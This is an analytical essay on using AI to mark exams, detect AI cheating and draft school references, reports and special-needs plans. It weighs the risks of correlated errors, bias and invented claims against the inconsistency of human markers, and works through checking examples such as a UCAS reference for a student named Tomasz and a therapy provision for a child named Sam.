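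The argument for a human marker also depends on the type of question. It is weak when the only correct answer is 42, because experts exercised their judgement when they wrote the question and the mark scheme, and very little is left for the marker to do. On a ten-mark science question, the marker has to recognise correct points in unexpected wording. The argument is strong for an essay, where the marker has to decide which description of quality fits best and then choose a mark within that level. These differences are a reason to doubt any rule that treats all marking alike.

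A model can also be accurate overall but unfair to a small group. For example, if 5% of candidates each lose three marks because of their writing style, and everyone else gets the right mark, the average loss is only 0.15 marks. Ofqual notes that studies have found differences in how well AI marks the work of different demographic groups. To find such unfairness, an exam board would have to check each group's marks separately, and it can do so only for groups it has recorded.

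### When one error repeats

If a model marks apostrophes in an odd way, this affects every script it marks, whereas a human examiner who does the same affects only the scripts allocated to them.

A little arithmetic shows why that matters for an individual student. A qualification might include five essays, each marked by a different examiner. If the examiners' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of two marks, the errors partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is:

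2 × √5 ≈ 4.5 marks

If one model marks all five essays and takes two marks off each because it undervalues this student's plain style, the errors don't cancel and the student loses 10 marks. Real examiners share some prejudices, so their errors aren't fully independent, but they are more independent than those of one model marking every essay.

If the model were equally harsh on everyone, the damage would be small, because the exam board could lower the grade boundaries (the marks needed for each grade). Ofqual (2026) reminds schools that these already change from year to year. But when only some students have lost marks, lowering the boundaries can't help, because everyone else benefits too.

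In 2025, AI gave wrong scores to about 1,400 state test essays in Massachusetts. Such a fault is hard to see in the overall figures. The essays were only 0.19% of the total, so even if each had lost six points, as one in Lowell did, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points.

Both sides can cite this case. The error reached schools because most essays had no human scorer, and a teacher who read the work caught it. But 99.8% of the essays were unaffected, and the state fixed the problem within weeks. An error with one cause is more dangerous before anyone notices it but easier to repair afterwards. If hundreds of tired human scorers had made 1,400 separate mistakes, no single investigation could have found them all.

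### Harm that a correction can't undo

Massachusetts could correct its scores because they were still preliminary. But a student whose A-level grade is corrected in October may find that the university course filled up in August. A child wrongly placed in a lower maths set for a year misses harder material, which they will still need to learn after moving up.

This is the main reason to require human review before a decision instead of offering an appeal after it. Appeals also depend on someone noticing the mistake. Families with time and confidence are more likely to challenge a mark, and hardly anyone challenges one that is too generous.

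Discipline over exam cheating has some of the heaviest consequences. Bauckham (2026) reports in *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026* that students lost an entire GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases in 2025 and lost marks in nearly 2,000 more. Those figures cover all malpractice, including phones in exam halls, but JCQ's penalties for passing off AI text as one's own include disqualification and a ban of several years on taking qualifications.

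Schools can buy software that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of work. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest work, a college that checked 1,000 honest pieces of coursework would place ten innocent students under suspicion. Students also can't answer a detector's score in the way they could answer a teacher who had found the copied source.

JCQ considers that staff who work with students regularly, and know their usual standard, are normally best placed to judge whether those students have misused AI. A teacher can ask a student to explain a paragraph, or can compare the coursework with essays the student wrote in class. Schools are also under pressure to catch cheats. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises awarding organisations on what "all reasonable steps" against AI misuse might look like, and a busy school could easily mistake running every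 essay through a detector for a reasonable step.

### Human markers are inconsistent too

In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association argues that AI should be judged on whether it can make the whole marking process more accurate and fair, not on whether it is perfect. Exam boards use double marking, moderation and statistical checks because human markers get tired, shift their standards over time and disagree. Defenders of the limits have to answer this argument, even though the association is an industry body whose members include technology suppliers as well as awarding organisations, and many of them would gain from wider use of AI marking.

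The GCSE data support the premise, since two examiners marking the same English answers fell well short of perfect agreement. A student whose essay happens to go to the harsher examiner is also treated unjustly, and no rule requires anyone to tell them.

The association describes a project as evidence that AI can do better. In it, an AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and sent answers to a person when its confidence was low. The association doesn't identify the project or the subject, and 91% agreement would be much more impressive for 20-mark essays than for one-word answers. Across 20,000 responses, up to 1,800 would differ from the benchmark, and the figure doesn't show how large the differences were or whether they were concentrated among particular kinds of student.

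The project also appears to have used AI as more than an assistant. If only low-confidence answers went to a person, the AI was the sole marker of the rest, which Ofqual doesn't allow in the qualifications it regulates. The association argues that human oversight is essential but shouldn't be a reason to avoid innovation. The disagreement is over whether people can oversee a system instead of reading each student's work.

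RM's blog post *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow in England. RM is adding AI marking to its own platform. If those countries publish their results, English regulators will have better evidence than a pilot could give them.

### Is there a double standard on explanations?

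A common objection to AI marking is that nobody can fully explain how a language model arrives at a mark such as 14 out of 20. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An examiner who gives an essay 14 can offer reasons, but decades of psychological research suggest that people often don't know what led them to a decision. Ofqual accepts this last point and cites Zerilli's paper for it.

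In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure rejects the comparison between opaque algorithms and opaque human brains because it treats a human decision-maker as an isolated mind. Judges and officials work inside institutions that make them give reasons in public and let other people contest those reasons, partly because individual minds are so unreliable. Using an opaque algorithm in the same role weakens that arrangement, even if the human brain it replaces is also opaque.

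Marking fits Maclure's description quite well. Exam boards train examiners on a shared mark scheme, senior examiners can question a mark, and students can ask for a review. A second examiner can check the first examiner's stated reasons against the script, so it hardly matters what the first was really thinking.

But a person could test an AI's stated reasons against the script in the same way, so Maclure's argument shows only that somebody must be able to read the script, disagree and change the mark, not that the first marker must be human. A board that replaced its examiners with a model would gradually lose the people who can do that. Ofqual lists this loss of marking expertise among the risks of AI marking, and improving the model would not remove it.

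Exam boards could avoid a double standard by giving human and AI markers the same test. Examiners go through standardisation, where they learn to apply the mark scheme as senior examiners do. A model could be put through the same exercise for each paper, with deliberately unusual answers added, and the board could publish both sets of results. The demand for fresh evidence on every exam would then be no stricter for AI than for people. If the model marked more accurately, the objection that nobody can explain it would be a weak reason to prefer human examiners.

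Bauckham's argument from trust would still apply, though it can sound like deference to prejudice. A qualification is useful only if employers and universities trust it. If they stopped trusting AI-marked grades, students would suffer even if the grades were right. Public opinion can also change, and using AI openly in a limited role first is the way to find out whether it will.

### People who check are worse than people who mark

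The English limit depends on a person judging the work. Ofqual warns that people may be worse at checking a task than at doing it, especially when most of what they check is correct. The working paper also cites a legal argument that if a person approves an AI's decision without scrutiny, the AI has made the decision. Under that argument, a school could name an assessor for every mark and still have an AI deciding them all.

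Using AI only to flag marks that look wrong, after an examiner has read and marked the script as usual, avoids much of this. The examiner's judgement doesn't start from the AI's mark, and the AI's mistakes lead only to some unnecessary rereading. The check also catches some of the human inconsistency that the e-Assessment Association complains about. But it doesn't save marking time, which is the most common reason for wanting AI.

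### Why placement is harder to automate than marking

Anyone can check a mark against a mark scheme, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether a 12-year-old belongs in the top maths set. The school can only see how the child does in the set it chose, not how the same child would have done in the other one.

An AI placement tool is very difficult to test because the placement itself can affect a pupil's later results. If the tool puts a pupil in the lower set and he gets a modest grade four years later, it looks accurate, although the lower set may have taught him less. Training a model on past placements doesn't solve this, because they show where teachers put children but not whether the teachers were right. The EU, which lists placement tools as high-risk, and New York City both have good reason to be wary.

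Teachers' placement decisions are open to the same objection, and can also be biased. AI could help without making any recommendation, by listing the children whose test scores and classwork are well above the average for their set, so that the head of maths could review each case. New York's March guidance allowed something like this in its yellow category, in which AI could find patterns in data for educators to interpret using their knowledge of each student. The ban for 2026–27 makes it doubtful whether a school there could still use such a list to move a child up.

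## References, school reports and special-needs documents

References, reports and special-needs documents describe a person, so the evidence for them is scattered across markbooks, registers and colleagues' memories. Amina's teacher could check the comment about William's tactics by rereading her essay, but if an AI-drafted reference says that Amina is resilient, there is no single piece of work to check it against. The teacher may approve the claim because it sounds like a fair thing to say about a pleasant student.

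The reader is also less able to spot mistakes. Amina knew what was in her essay and could have told her teacher that the comment was wrong. An admissions tutor who has never met her can't check a reference or report that way, and neither can a council officer deciding what help a child should get, but both will act on what the school sends them.

### What UCAS asks of a referee

UCAS runs the shared application system for UK universities. Its *Adviser Guide 2027* tells schools that the person who writes or compiles a reference should know the student's academic ability and circumstances well. The named referee does not have to be the writer, but universities may contact the referee about the reference. Where possible, UCAS wants another member of staff to approve the text.

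It is quite normal for a form tutor to combine notes from three subject teachers, and it is hard to see why using AI to combine them would be wrong in principle. The UCAS guidance on writing references doesn't mention AI, but a five-minute course on UCAS's *Professional Development Platform* covers AI in applications, including whether staff can use it for references. Referees should take the course before they start.

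Under the written guidance, a reference should be factual, specific and concise, with evidence such as assessment scores or the student's standing in the year group. It has up to three parts: a statement about the school, any extenuating circumstances, and other information relevant to the course. Schools can reuse the first part for every student. The second requires the student's consent, which is easy to overlook when AI writes the draft. If a teacher pastes in pastoral notes, the draft may mention a bereavement the student never agreed to share.

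UCAS sends the same reference to every university the student has chosen and tells referees not to name any of them. *Pulp fiction*, a Times Higher Education guide for counsellors, nevertheless lists the target universities among the details ChatGPT needs to produce a useful template. It is safest to leave the names out of the prompt.

An invented claim can hurt a student who did nothing wrong. If a reference contains false or misleading information, UCAS and the universities can cancel the application and withdraw offers. The guide's glossary defines fraud to include false information from a referee, with no mention of intent. UCAS might well be lenient about an honest mistake, but it won't change a reference after receiving it, so the school would have to contact each university itself.

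### What the Common App asks of a recommender

Many US colleges share an application system called the Common App. Its teacher form includes 16 ratings, a letter of up to 1,000 words and a signature (Common App, 2026). The ratings cover qualities such as integrity and reaction to setbacks, and run from "below average" to "one of the top few encountered in my career". The counselor form includes a similar letter, which the counselor can decline to write (Common App, 2026). Neither form has a question about whether the writer used AI.

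Each rating also has a "No basis" option, which matters more when AI is involved. A model that has seen only a transcript has no basis for rating a student's concern for others, but it will usually suggest a rating if a teacher asks for one. It also lacks a teacher's years of experience with other students, which would give it a basis for comparison.

The Common App's fraud policy, as the University of Notre Dame quotes it, forbids people to present the substantive output of AI as their own original work. Notre Dame applies this to applicants. Thacker (2026), in *The Letter of Recommendation AI Blind Spot Colleges Ignore*, argues that the policy doesn't cover recommenders, and found that none of 174 universities included recommendation letters in the formal scope of their AI policies. The article appears on the site of a company that sells AI checks on application essays and so has a reason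 to stress the gap. Penn Admissions' *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* tells counselors and teachers only that their letters carry weight because they reflect direct knowledge of the student, and doesn't ban AI drafts.

The American School Counselor Association's *The School Counselor and Letters of Recommendation* (2020, revised 2026) tells counselors to provide the content and judgement themselves and to use AI only for minor editing. It also says they shouldn't sign letters they haven't written. NACAC (2025), the wider admissions association, added AI to its ethics guide, but the wording that PCACAC quotes is vaguer and asks only that any use fit shared values such as transparency and fairness.

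The same draft could therefore be acceptable in England and improper in an American counselor's office, partly because the two documents serve different purposes. UCAS wants short factual statements, which an AI can assemble from good notes. Common App's *Writing effective letters of recommendation* (2025) advises recommenders to "tell a story that only you can tell", which an AI can't do unless the teacher gives it the story.

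American students and school staff already use AI in college applications, well ahead of the rules. EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which about one in three students and teachers had used AI for college essays or recommendation letters. Honner, in *AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, recalls finding a button for composing letters with AI in Naviance, a widely used admissions portal. Workload helps explain the temptation. Thacker cites a counselor who writes 120 to 150 letters a year, and at 45 minutes each, 120 letters would take 90 hours.

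### The referee's duty of care in English law

A person who gives a reference in England must take reasonable care over it, and may have to compensate its subject if carelessness causes a loss. The House of Lords established this in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), where a company had given a former salesman a damning reference that questioned his honesty. The trial judge found that he had been incompetent but not dishonest, and that the company had prepared the reference carelessly. He couldn't win a defamation claim because the law protects honest referees, even mistaken ones, but the Lords allowed his claim in negligence.

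The Court of Appeal held in *Bartholomew v London Borough of Hackney* that a reference must be true, accurate and fair in substance, though it needn't be comprehensive. A reference can still be unfair if its statements are all true but together give a false impression.

Both cases involved employers, but the same reasoning very probably applies to schools, since the student depends on the reference and can't write it. The Lords also accepted in *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000) that education professionals can owe pupils a duty of care. A university that relied on a careless reference might have its own claim, though it would struggle to show much loss.

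The duty is to take reasonable care, which doesn't mean getting everything right. A teacher who copies a mark from the official markbook has probably met that duty even if the markbook is wrong. A teacher who approves an AI-drafted sentence about a prize that nobody at the school has heard of probably hasn't, and can't blame the AI, because software can't owe a duty. The school would normally be liable for its teacher's negligence. The student would still have to prove that the error caused the university to reject them, which is difficult when the university gives no detailed reasons.

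### Gender and racial bias in AI-written letters

The best-known early test of gender bias in AI-written reference letters is *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), by Wan, Pu and colleagues. They had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, write letters, some from a few basic details and others from a biography in male and female versions. Words such as "expert" and "integrity" appeared more often in letters for men, and words such as "warm" and "delight" appeared more often in letters for women.

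They also separated material the models had invented from material taken from the biography, and found that the invented material made the bias worse. As with feedback on essays, a reviewer can't see bias in a single letter, but they can strike out any sentence that has no source, which will remove some of the bias.

In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2025), Wan and Chang tested newer models (ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral). They measured agency, meaning how far a text presents someone as leading and achieving rather than helping others. The gender gap tended to be larger in the models' texts than in human ones, and descriptions of Black women were among the lowest in agency. Telling the models to avoid bias didn't reliably reduce it and often made it worse, so a school can't rely on adding "be fair" to its prompt.

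Those models are old, and current ones may do better or worse. A school or supplier can check by running the same name-swap test as for essay feedback and counting how many sentences describe achievements.

Human letters aren't neutral either. ASCA cites research in which lower-income students were less likely to get a letter and got worse ones when they did. *Differences and Disparities in Letters of Recommendation from School Counselors* analysed over 600,000 Common App applications and found sizeable differences between groups in the length and content of letters. Many of these differences changed a great deal when the researchers compared similar students or letters by the same counselor. A tool that gave every overstretched counselor a decent first draft might narrow the gap between rich and poor schools, even if it described girls as warmer than boys.

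### Tracing a four-sentence reference

Tomasz, who is 17, is applying to study chemistry. His form tutor gives an AI some notes and gets this draft for the last part of his UCAS reference:

"Tomasz averaged 81% in his Year 12 chemistry assessments, the second-highest result in a group of 22. In a practical on reaction rates, he worked out that a faulty water bath was distorting the results and repeated the experiment. He has tutored two younger pupils in maths every week since September. He is a natural leader and is widely admired for his resilience."

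The tutor looks for a source for each claim.

| Claim | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged 81%, second in a group of 22 | Chemistry markbook | Keep |
| Spotted the faulty water bath and repeated the experiment | Dr Okafor, who taught the practical | Keep |
| Has tutored two pupils weekly since September | Mrs Lewis's tutoring register, which shows one pupil since November | Correct |
| Is a natural leader, admired and resilient | No record, and neither colleague can think of an example | Remove |

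The reference now reads:

"Tomasz averaged 81% in his Year 12 chemistry assessments, the second-highest result in a group of 22. In a practical on reaction rates, he worked out that a faulty water bath was distorting the results and repeated the experiment. He has tutored a younger pupil in maths every week since November."

The draft's last sentence, which called Tomasz resilient, may have been true, but the tutor removed it because nobody could support it. The tutor would put something back if a colleague remembered Tomasz retaking a module after a bad result. Asking the AI where it got "resilient" wouldn't settle whether the description was accurate, because the AI could invent the explanation too.

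The error in the third sentence is more dangerous because it is nearly right, and a tutor who vaguely knew about the tutoring would have approved it. UCAS recommends involving a second member of staff anyway, and that person can check the table against its sources in a few minutes. The school should keep the table with its copy of the reference, because the table is also good evidence of reasonable care.

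Collecting the sources before drafting is quicker. If each subject teacher sends one fact and its source, the tutor only has to check that the AI hasn't changed or added anything. When nobody on the staff knows a student well, somebody has to find out about them. A counselor writing in Edutopia's *AI in Education* inherited 30 seniors shortly before their letters were due and interviewed all of them.

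### Report comments built from grades and attendance

School reports have the same weakness on a much larger scale. A teacher may have 200 to write and only a spreadsheet to write them from. Take a 12-year-old called Leah, whose row for science shows that she is working at the expected level, with an effort score of 3 out of 4 and attendance of 86%. From this, an AI might write:

"Leah is an enthusiastic scientist who contributes thoughtfully to discussions. Her absences have held back her progress, and she should aim to show greater commitment next term."

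The row contains nothing about enthusiasm or discussions. The model added them because comments about children with decent effort scores often mention them. It also treated Leah's attendance figure as a cause of slow progress, and then as a flaw in her character. Attendance of 86% means about 27 days away over a 190-day school year, and if Leah spent them in hospital, her parents will remember that sentence for a long time.

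Pupils with similar data also get similar comments. Asking the AI to vary the wording can make this worse, because it may call one child "curious" and the next "determined" when their data are identical. Parents will reasonably assume that the words reflect a real difference between the children.

Teachers used stock phrases long before AI, often from shared comment banks, and many of those reports contained little about the individual child. But a teacher who picked "needs to contribute more in class" from a bank at least had to decide that it fitted the child. A teacher can approve an AI-generated paragraph without making that decision.

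Teachers can fix this by giving the model something they have seen the student do. A note such as "Explained to her table why salt melts ice" takes about 30 seconds to type, or 100 minutes for 200 students. The reviewer can then delete any description of character that isn't supported by such an observation. If a school can't spare the 100 minutes, it would do better to send the grade and attendance figure without a comment than to add invented traits.

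### Rating skills beyond grades

Some schools want AI to help assess personal skills directly. The Mastery Transcript Consortium is a group of schools whose transcripts replace A to F grades with a record of progress in academic and "soft" skills such as collaboration. The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) reports that Legend.org, an AI company, bought the consortium in July 2026 and is developing assessment tools for the consortium's 400 schools. As of September, teachers were not yet using them to assess personal skills.

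The company plans to have AI assess communication from recordings of students' presentations. Its co-founder, Matt Sornson, mentions models that can analyse tone of voice, posture and eye contact. Sornson says AI would judge only the technical aspects of artwork, not whether a piece is "good", but the list of those aspects includes originality, which is hardly technical.

A recording gives the reviewer something to check, which a reference usually lacks. A teacher can watch the presentation and disagree with the rating. It is harder to judge whether the AI is measuring the right thing. An autistic student may explain an idea very well while looking at the floor, and a student with a stammer may have an unusual rhythm of speech. If eye contact or speech rhythm counts towards "communication", a college could read in the transcript that these students communicate badly. Educators and researchers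 are still working out what the indicators should be, so schools have time to object to such measures. In the EU, a tool that inferred nervousness from a student's voice could also fall under the ban on emotion recognition in schools.

Sornson says that AI will do the "first pass" and the teacher will always choose the final grade. That order makes the teacher likely to anchor on the AI's assessment, probably more so than when marking an essay, because few teachers have a firm idea of what separates a 3 from a 4 in collaboration. Having the teacher rate the presentation first would take little extra effort.

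### What special-needs plans contain

In the United States, public schools must have a written plan, called an individualized education program (IEP), for each child who qualifies for special education under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act. The IEP describes the child's current performance, sets measurable goals for the year, and lists the services the child will get, including how often and for how long. A team that includes the child's parents and teachers writes the IEP and reviews it at least once a year.

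In England, an education, health and care (EHC) plan is for children and young people up to 25 who need more help than a school can normally provide. The local authority writes the plan after gathering advice from the school, an educational psychologist and others. Section B describes the special educational needs, and Section F sets out the provision to meet them. Under the Children and Families Act 2014, the authority must secure the provision specified in Section F. Schools break the plan down into shorter-term targets, and some teachers already draft these with AI.

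### How AI drafting is used and what it achieves

A teacher might give the model a child's test results and ask for three goals, or a caseworker might have it condense six professional reports into the sections of a plan. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US non-profit, 57% of special education teachers had used AI to help with IEPs or similar disability plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% a year earlier. About 15% had used it to write a whole plan. New York City's ban on using AI to make decisions about students seems to rule out letting AI choose the services in a plan.

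The evidence on quality is encouraging but narrow. Rakap and Balikci (2024) randomly assigned 30 special education teachers to use ChatGPT or work without it when writing goals for preschool children with autism. The goals written with ChatGPT scored higher for quality. Clear, measurable goals score well, and language models are good at writing them, but the scores are much less informative about whether a goal suits a particular child.

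The goal "By June, Maya will read 90 words a minute correctly, up from 45" is measurable. But if the 45 came from the model rather than an assessment, and Maya already reads 62, she could make no progress all year and still appear to have gained 17 words a minute. The school might then conclude that her support was working, or that she needed less of it. Someone has to trace the starting figure to a dated assessment, as Tomasz's tutor traced his 81%.

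Good evidence on time saved is harder to find. Drafting is only part of the work, since staff also have to assess the child, meet the parents and agree on the support. A caseworker who uses AI to summarise six reports must still read all six to know whether the summary is right. These reports contain health information, so staff should use only a system their school or authority has approved for such information.

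### How a vague sentence loses support

A speech therapist recommends that Sam, who is seven, have 45 minutes of individual therapy every week. The AI draft of Section F reads: "Sam will benefit from regular opportunities to develop his speech and language skills." Nothing in it is false, and a busy caseworker could easily approve it.

The therapist's version gives Sam 28.5 hours of therapy over a 38-week school year, while the draft guarantees him no particular amount. The authority could offer a group session twice a term and argue that this was regular, and his parents would have little to enforce. They could appeal to a tribunal to have the wording changed, but that takes months, and Sam would go without therapy in the meantime.

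Language models are prone to writing vague plans because summaries leave out detail, and the detail in Section F of an education, health and care plan sets out what the child is entitled to. People write vague plans too, often to protect a budget. England's statutory guidance says that provision should be detailed, specific and normally quantified. AI can produce many more vague sentences that read as though someone had thought about the child.

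Repeating an old plan can be just as harmful. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the US Supreme Court considered the case of an autistic boy whose IEPs repeated largely the same goals from year to year, which suggested that he wasn't making meaningful progress. The court held that a plan must be reasonably calculated to let a child make progress appropriate to his circumstances. A teacher who gives an AI last year's IEP and asks for an update may well get the same goals, reworded.

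The reviewer should check the draft against each professional's report to make sure every recommendation has kept its amount, frequency and provider. AI can help by listing phrases such as "regular", "access to" or "as appropriate" for a person to replace with figures from the reports. If the professional's own advice is vague, the caseworker has to ask them for specifics, because a figure the AI supplied would be a guess. In England, parents get at least 15 days to comment on a draft EHC plan, and Sam's parents should spend some of that time comparing Section F with the therapist's report.
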